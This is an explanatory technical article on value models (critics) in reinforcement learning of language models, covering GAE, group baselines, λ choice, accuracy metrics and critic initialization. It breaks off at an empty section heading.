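# Training value models for reinforcement learning of language models

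## What is a value model, and what does it do in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a model from scores rather than from examples to copy. A language model writes responses to prompts, a procedure scores each finished response, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the actor, or policy. A value model, or critic, is a second network that reads a partly written response and predicts the score it will get once the actor finishes it.

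The prediction is useful because the score arrives only at the end of a response, which may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). If a long solution to a maths problem ends in a wrong answer, the score alone doesn't show whether the mistake was in the third line or the thirtieth. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A value model estimates the score at every point in the response, and a sudden fall in the estimate marks the likely mistake.

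### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning theory describes any task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a state, an action, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this description to text generation. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the text so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$. The next state is the old one with the new token added to the end, and the episode ends when the actor writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

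The reward $r_t$ is usually zero at every token except the last, where it equals the outcome reward $R$ for the whole response. On maths problems, an automatic checker might give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. On open-ended tasks, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements of finished responses. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would shrink rewards that arrive later. Most work on language models sets $\gamma$ to 1, so the reward counts in full however long the response is.

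Text generation differs from most of the robotics tasks where these methods were developed because appending a chosen token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the actor, and anyone can return to an earlier state by feeding the same prefix back in. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses this to restart the actor from a prefix several times and average the rewards of the completions. That average is a brute-force estimate of the quantity a value model learns to predict.

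### Value and advantage

The value of a state under an actor $\pi$ is the reward to expect if that actor completes the response:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t].$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, this is just the probability that the actor gets the answer right from here. The action value $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ is the same expectation after the actor has also committed to the token $a_t$, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

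$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t].$$

When a language model generates text, choosing a token leads to exactly one next state, so $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ for every token before the last, and a token's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success. A token that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7 has an advantage of +0.2. Most tokens change it very little. When Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the change across whole reasoning steps on a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, most steps had little or no advantage over the one before.

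The actor's update uses these numbers as multipliers. Its basic form, the policy gradient, is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ denotes the actor's weights. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

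### Value models, reward models and critique models

A reward model and a value model can have the same architecture: a language model whose last layer produces one number instead of a distribution over next tokens. The numbers mean different things, though. A reward model's score belongs to a finished response and stays the same whoever wrote it. A value belongs to a prefix *and an actor*. Take a half-written solution that has just set up a difficult integral. An actor that is good at integrals might finish it correctly eight times in ten, and a weaker one twice in ten, so the same text has a value of 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, and both figures are right. It follows that every update to the actor makes its value model slightly out of date, while a reward model can stay frozen throughout. (There is a small exception on the reward side. Many systems add to the reward a penalty for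 drifting away from the original model, and that penalty does depend on the actor's current probabilities.)

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an early summarization experiment, shows that a reward model's output means little before the end of a response. The reward model's outputs were almost always negative at tokens other than the end-of-sequence token, for both good and bad summaries, because its training loss was computed only at the final position. The value model started as a copy of that reward model, and reinforcement learning then trained it to predict the eventual reward at every token.

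A process reward model is the model most similar to a value model, because it also gives intermediate scores, one per reasoning step. Some process reward models learn from people who mark each step as right or wrong, so their scores don't depend on any particular actor. Others learn from automatic labels, made by sampling completions from a step and counting how many succeed. Such a label is an estimate of the step's value for the actor that wrote the completions. Even then, training uses the two models differently. A process reward model's scores are part of the reward, so its mistakes change the actor's objective, while a value model's predictions are used only to calculate how far the reward was from what was expected.

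Critique models are less similar to value models because they write a judgement of a response, or comments on it, for the actor or a person to read. Some recent value models also write out reasoning first, but their final output is still a predicted reward.

### One iteration of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) brought value models into language model training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Applied to a language model, PPO repeats the following loop, shown with the settings from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

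1. **Sample.** The actor writes responses to a batch of prompts, 512 in this case, and the program stores the probability it gave to each token.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished response one number, which goes to the last token. Every token also receives a small penalty, $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\beta = 0.05$, if the actor now finds it more likely than the frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did. Averaged over the actor's samples, this penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions lie apart. In one logged summary the end token carried a score of 4.50 and the other tokens only their KL penalties.
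3. **Predict values.** The value model reads each response and produces one prediction per token. A single pass over the text is enough, since nothing new has to be written.
4. **Compute advantages.** The program combines rewards and predictions into one advantage per token, by the formula in the next subsection.
5. **Update the actor.** Several gradient steps, four passes over the batch here, raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower the rest, within limits.
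6. **Update the value model.** Gradient steps reduce the squared difference between each prediction and a target computed from the rewards. The simplest target is the reward that the response actually earned.

The limits in step 5 give the algorithm its name. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio between a token's probability under the updated actor and its probability when the actor sampled it. PPO maximizes

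$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing, so the gradient for that token vanishes. If the advantage is negative, the same thing happens below 0.08. The limit matters because the program reuses each batch for several steps. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the best run at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty (one task went badly enough to drag the whole average below zero).

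The advantages in step 4 have to come from the value model as it was before it trained on this batch. In the extreme case, a value model that had already memorized the batch would predict its outcomes exactly, so every advantage could be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Step 4 leaves a choice. To judge a token, one can compare the prediction before it with the prediction just after it, or wait for the final reward and compare with that. The first option leans entirely on the value model. The second leans on what really happened, which includes all the luck in the tokens that followed. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the standard way to blend the two, known as GAE. It starts from the one-step residual

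$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is now the value model's prediction, and counts the value after the end of the response as zero. The advantage is then a sum of this residual and all later ones, with weights that decay:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. When $\lambda = 0$, only the first residual remains. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward from this point on, minus the current prediction.

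For example, an actor attempts a problem in three steps, each standing in for a single token. The value model predicts 0.5 before the first step, 0.7 before the second and 0.1 before the third. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. The residuals are $0.7 - 0.5 = +0.2$, then $0.1 - 0.7 = -0.6$, then $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantages are as follows.

| Step | Prediction before it | Residual | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
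|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The middle figure for step 1 is $0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) + 0.25 \times (-0.1) = -0.125$.

If the predictions are right, step 1 helped and step 2 ruined the solution, and the update at $\lambda = 0$ treats them that way. At $\lambda = 1$, the update makes step 1 less likely even though it helped, because this response failed later. This averages out over many samples, because other responses that begin with the same step will succeed more often than the predicted 0.5, and their positive advantages will outweigh this negative one. In the meantime, each update is noisier. But if the 0.7 was wrong and step 1 was useless, $\lambda = 0$ reinforces it anyway, and more sampling does not correct the error until the value model improves. The summarization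 reproduction used $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives step 1 an advantage of about −0.46, very close to the $\lambda = 1$ result because the episode is short.

### Why subtracting a baseline does no harm

At $\lambda = 1$ the value model's only job is to supply a baseline, a quantity that the program subtracts from the reward before the update. It may seem odd that one can subtract the output of an imperfect network from the reward and still train towards the right goal. The reason is short. Let $b(s)$ be any quantity that does not depend on the action the actor takes in state $s$. Its average contribution to the policy gradient is

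$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so pushing them all up by the same amount has no effect on average.

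The baseline changes how noisy the training updates are. Suppose the actor solves a certain problem nine times in ten. Without a baseline, the multiplier is 1 for each correct response and 0 for each wrong one, so training keeps strongly reinforcing successes that were already very likely. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 changes the multipliers to +0.1 and −0.9. Their mean square drops from 0.9 to 0.09, and each rare failure now affects the update much more than each success.

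The proof needs the baseline to ignore the current action, and that condition has some bite. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, work out what else a baseline may draw on: a fixed reference answer is fine, while later tokens of the same response, or its reward, are not. The proof also stops applying in full once $\lambda$ drops below 1. The advantage then contains $V(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the token just chosen, and errors in it can bias the update as well as add noise. (PPO's clipping adds a further wrinkle. Whether it cuts off a token's gradient depends on the sign of the advantage, so once some tokens reach the limit, the baseline does have some effect on the average update.)

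### Group baselines: GRPO and leave-one-out

If all one needs is a baseline, a network is not the only place to get it. GRPO, group relative policy optimization, has the actor write $K$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j.$$

Every token of response $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. The rest of the algorithm is similar to PPO, including the clipping, but GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

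Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the rule about baselines, since $\bar{R}$ includes the response's own reward. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, avoids that by averaging only the others:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

In practice the difference is slight. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is $(K-1)/K$ times the leave-one-out advantage. With four responses and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 using the group mean, and +1 and −0.33 using leave-one-out. GRPO's update is therefore a quarter smaller, which a larger learning rate can undo.

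Dividing by the standard deviation has a more serious effect. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, because the rewards for those prompts vary little. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division for that reason. Lambert notes that this also reduces the weight on hard prompts where a single response found the answer, which may be worth learning from. When all the rewards in a group are equal, neither version gets a learning signal from the reward.

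The leave-one-out average equals, in expectation, the value of the prompt alone. A group baseline therefore estimates the same quantity as a value model at the start of a response, but it doesn't change as the response continues. In the three-step example, a group with a mean reward of 0.5 would give each step an advantage of −0.5 before scaling. The value model at $\lambda = 1$ gives −0.5, −0.7 and −0.1, so the most negative advantage goes to the second step, which lowered the expected reward most.

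### From PPO to group baselines, and partway back

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a value model with weights entirely separate from the actor's, so that early value updates could not damage what the actor had learned in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied the same method to general instructions. The researchers chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly to save compute, and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made the larger reward model a poor starting point for a value model.

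*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts four large models in a standard PPO setup: the actor, the reward model, the frozen reference model and the value model. Training updates only the actor and the value model, so the value model roughly doubles the training computation. Lambert adds that nobody had established good practice for turning a language model into a value model. Two methods that don't need a value model arrived in 2024: leave-one-out baselines for language models, and GRPO, which was introduced in a paper on DeepSeekMath. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO to train a reasoning model on automatically checked answers. A checker replaced the reward model and a group mean replaced the value model, so two of the four large models were no longer needed. Many reasoning projects then adopted the same approach.

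Interest in value models has since revived, largely because responses have grown longer. When a response runs to tens of thousands of tokens, a single advantage for the whole response gives little information about which parts helped. Training also can't use a group of responses until the slowest one finishes. Besta and colleagues name VAPO as a reasoning system that brought back PPO. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI and the Mila institute, based their 2026 work on value models on the same two problems. Methods without a value model still dominated practice when Yang and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2026.

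## What should a value model predict, and how is its accuracy measured?

Nobody observes the value of a prefix, because each response in a training run has only one ending. Training a value model therefore requires some other number as the label for each prefix, and the choice of label matters far more for long responses than for short ones.

### Three kinds of label

The simplest way to label the prefixes of a response is to give each one the response's final reward, $R$. This Monte Carlo target is right on average, because the rest of the response is a sample of what the actor writes from that prefix. But it is very noisy. If the actor succeeds from a prefix 70% of the time, the correct value is 0.7, but each label is either 0 or 1.

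The bootstrapped label, or λ-return, swaps part of the observed reward for the value model's own later predictions. Venkatraman and colleagues write it as the current prediction plus the GAE sum:

$$R_t^\lambda = V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward at the end, the terms rearrange into a weighted average,

$$R_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{D-1}R,$$

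where $D$ is the number of tokens still to come and every $V$ comes from the value model as it stood before the update. In the earlier three-step example, the predictions were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 and the answer was wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the labels for the three prefixes are 0, 0 and 0. At $\lambda = 0$ they are 0.7, 0.1 and 0, so each prefix simply gets the next prediction as its label. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.375, 0.05 and 0.

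The remaining option is the brute-force estimate mentioned earlier, the average of the rewards $R^{(k)}$ from $K$ fresh continuations:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}.$$

For a reward of 1 or 0 and a true success probability $p$, the three labels compare as follows.

| Label | Bias | Noise | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed final reward | None | Variance $p(1-p)$ | None |
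| λ-return, λ below 1 | Errors in the value model's later predictions | Usually lower, and lower still as λ falls | Almost none, since PPO computes the predictions anyway |
| Average of $K$ continuations | None | Variance $p(1-p)/K$ | $K$ generated continuations for every labelled prefix |

Averaging reduces the noise slowly. At $p = 0.5$ the standard error is 0.5 for one continuation, 0.17 for nine and 0.03 for 256. The amount of text to generate grows much faster than the noise falls. Sampling nine continuations from each step of a ten-step solution adds 90 continuations for one training response. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled nine per step and used the averages in place of a value model. A training step then took 380 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter actor, compared with 80 for PPO, and 583 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter actor, compared with 312 for PPO.

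Those were short maths solutions, capped at 1,024 tokens. For game-playing agents, *ProAct* (2026) describes such rollouts as impractically slow, because a 4-billion-parameter model needed three to six seconds for a single move. It instead has a random player finish the game, which produces over 1,000 continuations of the puzzle game 2048 in under three seconds. The resulting label has little noise, but it is the position's value for a random player, not for the model being trained.

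### How the final reward fades

The weighted average above puts weight $\lambda^{D-1}$ on the reward. For a prefix 1,000 tokens before the end, this weight is about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ at $\lambda = 0.99$ and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at $\lambda = 0.95$, which Lambert gives as a common default for language models.

The missing weight goes to the value model's predictions, mostly nearby ones. On average, they are about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens ahead, which is 20 tokens at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 at $\lambda = 0.99$. So the label for an early prefix of a long solution is roughly the value model's prediction for the same solution a sentence later. Information about the reward can still reach the start, but it takes many updates, because the predictions near the end have to become accurate first, then the ones just before them, and so on. The actor keeps changing in the meantime.

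Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that the default for language models was carried over from simulated robotics and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards accumulate throughout an episode and their total varies a great deal, so it is worth accepting some bias to get less noisy labels. A maths answer, by contrast, receives a single score within a known range. They add that a target built from the model's own predictions changes as the model changes, which can make training unstable, while at $\lambda = 1$ the value model is trained by ordinary regression to fixed numbers.

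### One λ for the value model and another for the actor

Their remedy, decoupled GAE, uses $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's target and a lower $\lambda$ for the actor's advantages. The reasoning is that noisy labels do little harm in regression, because the errors average out over many similar prefixes, while noise in the advantages directly affects the actor's update.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8,000-token context on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Plain PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ reached 5.6% accuracy with one attempt per problem. Their full method, VC-PPO, reached 41.9%, and GRPO reached 35.8%. VC-PPO reached 29.4% when they removed decoupling but kept value pretraining, which trains the value model on a fixed actor's responses before reinforcement learning begins. They also varied the actor's $\lambda$ while keeping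 the value target's $\lambda$ at 1.

| Actor's λ | AIME accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

The run without decoupling scored 29.4%, the same as the run with an actor's λ of 1, and two of the other three scores that Yuan and colleagues report for those runs also match. This suggests that the run without decoupling used a λ of 1 for both the actor and the value model. If so, the increase from 29.4% to 41.9% comes from lowering the actor's λ, and the ablation doesn't test whether the value model's λ should be 1.

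*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) does test that in a smaller experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. Any sound recipe should reach nearly 100% reward on so small a set. If it doesn't, the optimization is at fault, because the model can solve the problems and the reward signal is there. Qi, Zhou and Lee changed one component at a time and used accuracy on AIME 2025 to check for overfitting. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses.

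With $\lambda = 1$ for both the actor and the value model, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. The researchers replaced PPO's clipping rule with DPPO, which limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio, and training became stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 for both models made training unstable again, so they kept that setting as a stress test for the next changes. Restricting value predictions to the range of possible rewards helped. Returning only the value target to $\lambda = 1$, with the actor still at 0.99, then made reward steadier and faster to rise. This is fairly direct evidence for the Monte Carlo target, though it comes from one small model on one deliberately easy dataset.

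When the actor's λ is below 1, the value model's predictions at later tokens bias the actor's gradient, and training the value model better reduces this bias. Yuan and colleagues also derive that an arbitrary value model adds no bias, which is slightly overstated because their algebra removes only the prediction at the current token.

### Setting λ by the length of the response

Any fixed λ below 1 treats short and long responses very differently. At 0.99, the first token of a 100-token answer gets over a third of its signal from the real reward, and the first token of a 10,000-token answer gets essentially none. VAPO, a later PPO system for long reasoning, therefore ties the actor's λ to the response length $L$:

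$$\lambda(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The weight on the final reward at the first token is then about $\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L}$, which approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ as $L$ grows. For long responses, the weight at the earliest tokens therefore depends almost entirely on $\alpha$, not on the length.

| Response length | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
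| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.08 |

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses $\alpha$ to control how much the actor relies on its value model. The minimum weight on the observed outcome is about 0.000045 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 0.14 when it is 0.5, and 0.51 when it is 1.5.

In the small test by Qi and colleagues, training with the actor's λ fixed at 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy peaked and then fell. With λ fixed at 1, accuracy did not decline, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive rule with $\alpha = 0.4$ gave the best compromise of the three.

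Venkatraman and colleagues found that moving λ even slightly away from 1 can matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They set the actor's λ to $0.4^{1/8192} \approx 0.999888$, so that the final reward would keep 40% of its weight over 8,192 tokens. This gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, both with an ordinary value model and with one that could see the reference answer.

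The result rests on two random seeds and one set of tasks, but it casts doubt on many earlier comparisons. Researchers who tried 0.95, perhaps 0.99, and 1.0 on long responses were comparing almost total bootstrapping with none, and a preference for 1.0 doesn't show how values in the narrow range just below it would perform. In the length-adaptive formula, 0.999888 at 8,192 tokens corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.1, so the two studies settled on very different weights for the observed reward, 40% here and 8% in the other.

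### Measures of accuracy

Because the true values are unavailable, every measure of a value model's accuracy compares its predictions with a substitute. It helps to keep track of which substitute each measure uses.

The most direct substitute is the average of many continuations. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and reference,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|V(s_i) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_i)\big|.$$

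*Hista and Numca* (2026) builds a benchmark on this measure, with prefixes from several reasoning domains and many continuations per prefix. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers tend to use it for occasional audits.

Explained variance is cheap enough to log at every update:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target} - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}.$$

A constant prediction gets 0, and a model that does worse than a constant gets a negative number. When the target is the observed reward and the actor's λ is 1, the quantity $R - V$ is exactly the actor's advantage, so, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, explained variance is the share of the advantage's variance that the value model removes. (Some authors, Kazemnejad and colleagues among them, put squared errors in the numerator instead of a variance. Their version penalizes predictions that are all too high by the same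 amount. The variance version ignores that.)

Calibration asks whether predictions work as probabilities. Of all the prefixes with a prediction near 0.7, about 70% should end in success. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction $\bar V_b$ and the success rate $\bar R_b$ in each bin, weighted by the number of prefixes $n_b$ in it:

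$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar V_b - \bar R_b\big|.$$

The Brier score is the mean of $(V - R)^2$. For rewards of 1 and 0, it equals the squared-error loss on Monte Carlo targets. It combines calibration and how well the model separates likely successes from likely failures in one number.

Ranking measures depend only on the order of predictions, not their scale. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A stricter test samples several next steps from the same prefix and checks whether the value model gives the best one its highest prediction. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares value models by this top-choice accuracy and by approximation error.

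These measures can disagree badly. For example, an actor might solve half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with nothing in a response changing those odds until the last few tokens. The table compares three value models for this actor. The exact model predicts each problem's true solve rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The constant model predicts 0.5 for every problem. The shuffled model predicts 0.9 for a random half of the problems and 0.1 for the rest. The last column uses bootstrapped targets for prefixes far from the end, with a fixed λ such as 0.95.

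| Value model | MAE | Brier | ECE | AUC | EV, observed reward | EV, bootstrapped target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 | about 1 |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| Shuffled | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.64 | about 1 |

A low calibration error means little by itself, since the constant model is perfectly calibrated but useless. The exact model's explained variance on observed rewards is only 0.64, because the remaining variation is due to chance and can't be predicted. A value of 0.64 might therefore be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. The shuffled model's predictions are unrelated to success, yet its explained variance on its own bootstrapped targets is nearly perfect.

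### Why a bootstrapped target flatters the value model

Qi and colleagues saw something very similar to that last column in a small test. While the value target still used $\lambda = 0.99$, explained variance climbed rapidly towards 1. The value model looked excellent by that measure, but the actor's training was unstable throughout.

Explained variance was implausibly high because the target was made up largely of the network's own predictions. A thousand tokens before the end, 99.996% of the target comes from predictions that the same network made just before the update, mostly for prefixes at most a few hundred tokens longer than the current one. These prefixes share nearly all their text with the current one, so their predictions are usually similar, and one update changes the network only slightly. The network can therefore match the target almost perfectly by repeating its earlier predictions,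 even if they are unrelated to the reward. Explained variance fell to a plausible level when Qi and colleagues trained on the observed reward and measured against it. A reported explained variance is hard to interpret without knowing the λ of its target.

### Tests of PPO's value networks

The best-known audit of value networks in language model training, published by Kazemnejad and colleagues in 2025, is early evidence from models that are now old. They trained value networks with PPO on two sets of maths problems. They used $\lambda = 1$, which a search over settings had picked, so bootstrapping can't explain their results. They then ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to the MATH problems, and treated the average reward as the step's true value.

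A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that average. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% over training, while estimates made by averaging nine fresh continuations were between 70% and 90% accurate. The network often gave high values to prefixes from which the actor almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones.

Both figures need careful interpretation. At a true value of 0.5, the reference has a standard error of 0.03, so even a perfect predictor would differ from it by more than 0.05 about one time in ten. An average of nine continuations can't fall within 0.05 of 0.5, because the nearest possible values are 0.44 and 0.56. The high score for nine continuations must come largely from prefixes that the actor nearly always or nearly never completes correctly, where there is little noise.

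The value network did worse on the ranking test. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and measured how often each method picked the one with the highest true value. The value network's accuracy stayed near chance, which is 20%, for most of training. The nine-continuation averages picked the best step with high accuracy throughout, so the task was feasible.

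Yet the explained variance of these same networks was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is usually taken to mean that a value model is well trained. Both results can hold because most of the variation in value is between problems, some easy for the actor and some hopeless, and a network can predict this variation from the prompt and the general look of a solution. Choosing among five continuations of one prefix depends on much smaller differences. The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of the sampled averages shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble text the network has already trained on, while later steps are too varied for memorization to help.

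More accurate values improved the actor. VinePPO differs from PPO only in using averages over sampled continuations as its values. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it reached PPO's best accuracy in nine times fewer updates and a third of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 2.8 times fewer updates and about two thirds of the time. Increasing the number of continuations per step from one to three to nine kept improving the smaller model. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, which made continuations quick to generate, so the time savings may not carry over to responses ten or twenty times as long.

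### Flat predictions

Newer work finds a similar weakness. *Hista and Numca* reports that PPO's value networks regularly degenerate into a simplistic baseline with no useful guidance about individual steps. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls the problem value flattening and traces part of it to the Monte Carlo target, the one that this section has so far made look best. All $T$ prefixes of a response share the label $R$, and the average squared error over them splits exactly in two:

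$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(V(s_t)-R\big)^2 = \big(\bar V - R\big)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(V(s_t)-\bar V\big)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the mean prediction over the response. The second term is a penalty on any variation within the response. With unlimited data this would do no harm, since different responses pass through the same prefix and end differently, and the true values still give the lowest loss overall. In practice the value model sees nearly every long prefix once, with one label, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to estimate how the whole response will turn out and repeat that number at every token.

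A flat value model can have respectable explained variance and still be no better than a group baseline at identifying which step mattered. To detect flatness, *TPPO* (2026) picks points at fixed fractions of a response and estimates the value at each by sampling continuations. It then compares the change in estimated value between neighbouring points with the change in the value model's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the advantages at two points is exactly the change in predicted value, so the test directly checks differences in the actor's training signal. The test covers whole segments and can't confirm the sign of the change at any single token.

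For everyday monitoring, explained variance may still be good enough, provided the target is the observed reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) scored nine checkpoints of a value model on responses from ten actors, each of which answered the same 512 problems 32 times. Across the checkpoints, explained variance and the AUC within each problem had a correlation of 0.98 (0.91 for the figure logged during training). The within-problem AUC on finished responses was between 0.61 and 0.76. The correlation is limited evidence because it covers the checkpoints of a single value model, and because ranking different answers to a problem is easier than ranking five next steps from one prefix, the test that PPO's networks failed.

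Between training steps 200 and 300, overall AUC rose, but precision at a fixed threshold (the share of responses scoring above it that were correct) fell from 0.80 to 0.54. The later checkpoint ranked responses better but was less well calibrated, so its outputs were less reliable as probabilities.

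## How is a value model initialized and kept up to date with the actor?

Value models rarely start from random weights. Developers copy a trained language model, with a single linear output in place of next-token probabilities:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = w^\top h_t + b.$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's vector representation of the prefix $s_t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the output layer's weights. The value model usually starts as a copy of the actor or the reward model. A copy of the actor has an untrained output layer, so its first predictions are arbitrary. A copy of the reward model keeps an output layer that already produces scores on the right scale. Starting from the reward model became common practice in training from human feedback.

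### Why a reward model is a biased starting point

A reward model's outputs mean little before the end of a response. Yuan and colleagues found that these outputs tend to be lower at earlier tokens, and attributed this to the text being less complete. True values have no such trend, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values of its possible continuations. The average true value over many of the actor's own responses therefore stays level from the first token to the last.

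GAE turns the false trend into false advantages. Suppose the trend raises the predictions by 0.001 per token. Every residual is then +0.001, and each advantage is a $\lambda$-weighted sum of the residuals from that token onward. Far from the end of a response, the sum is about 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 1$, it is 1 for a token 1,000 places before the end. When Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages from their own runs, earlier tokens had more positive ones.

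As soon as training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell. The automatic checker did not reward brevity, so Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the advantages. One likely mechanism is that when a response stops early, its reward is compared with a prediction that is still too low, so stopping looks like a good decision.

### Value pretraining on a frozen actor

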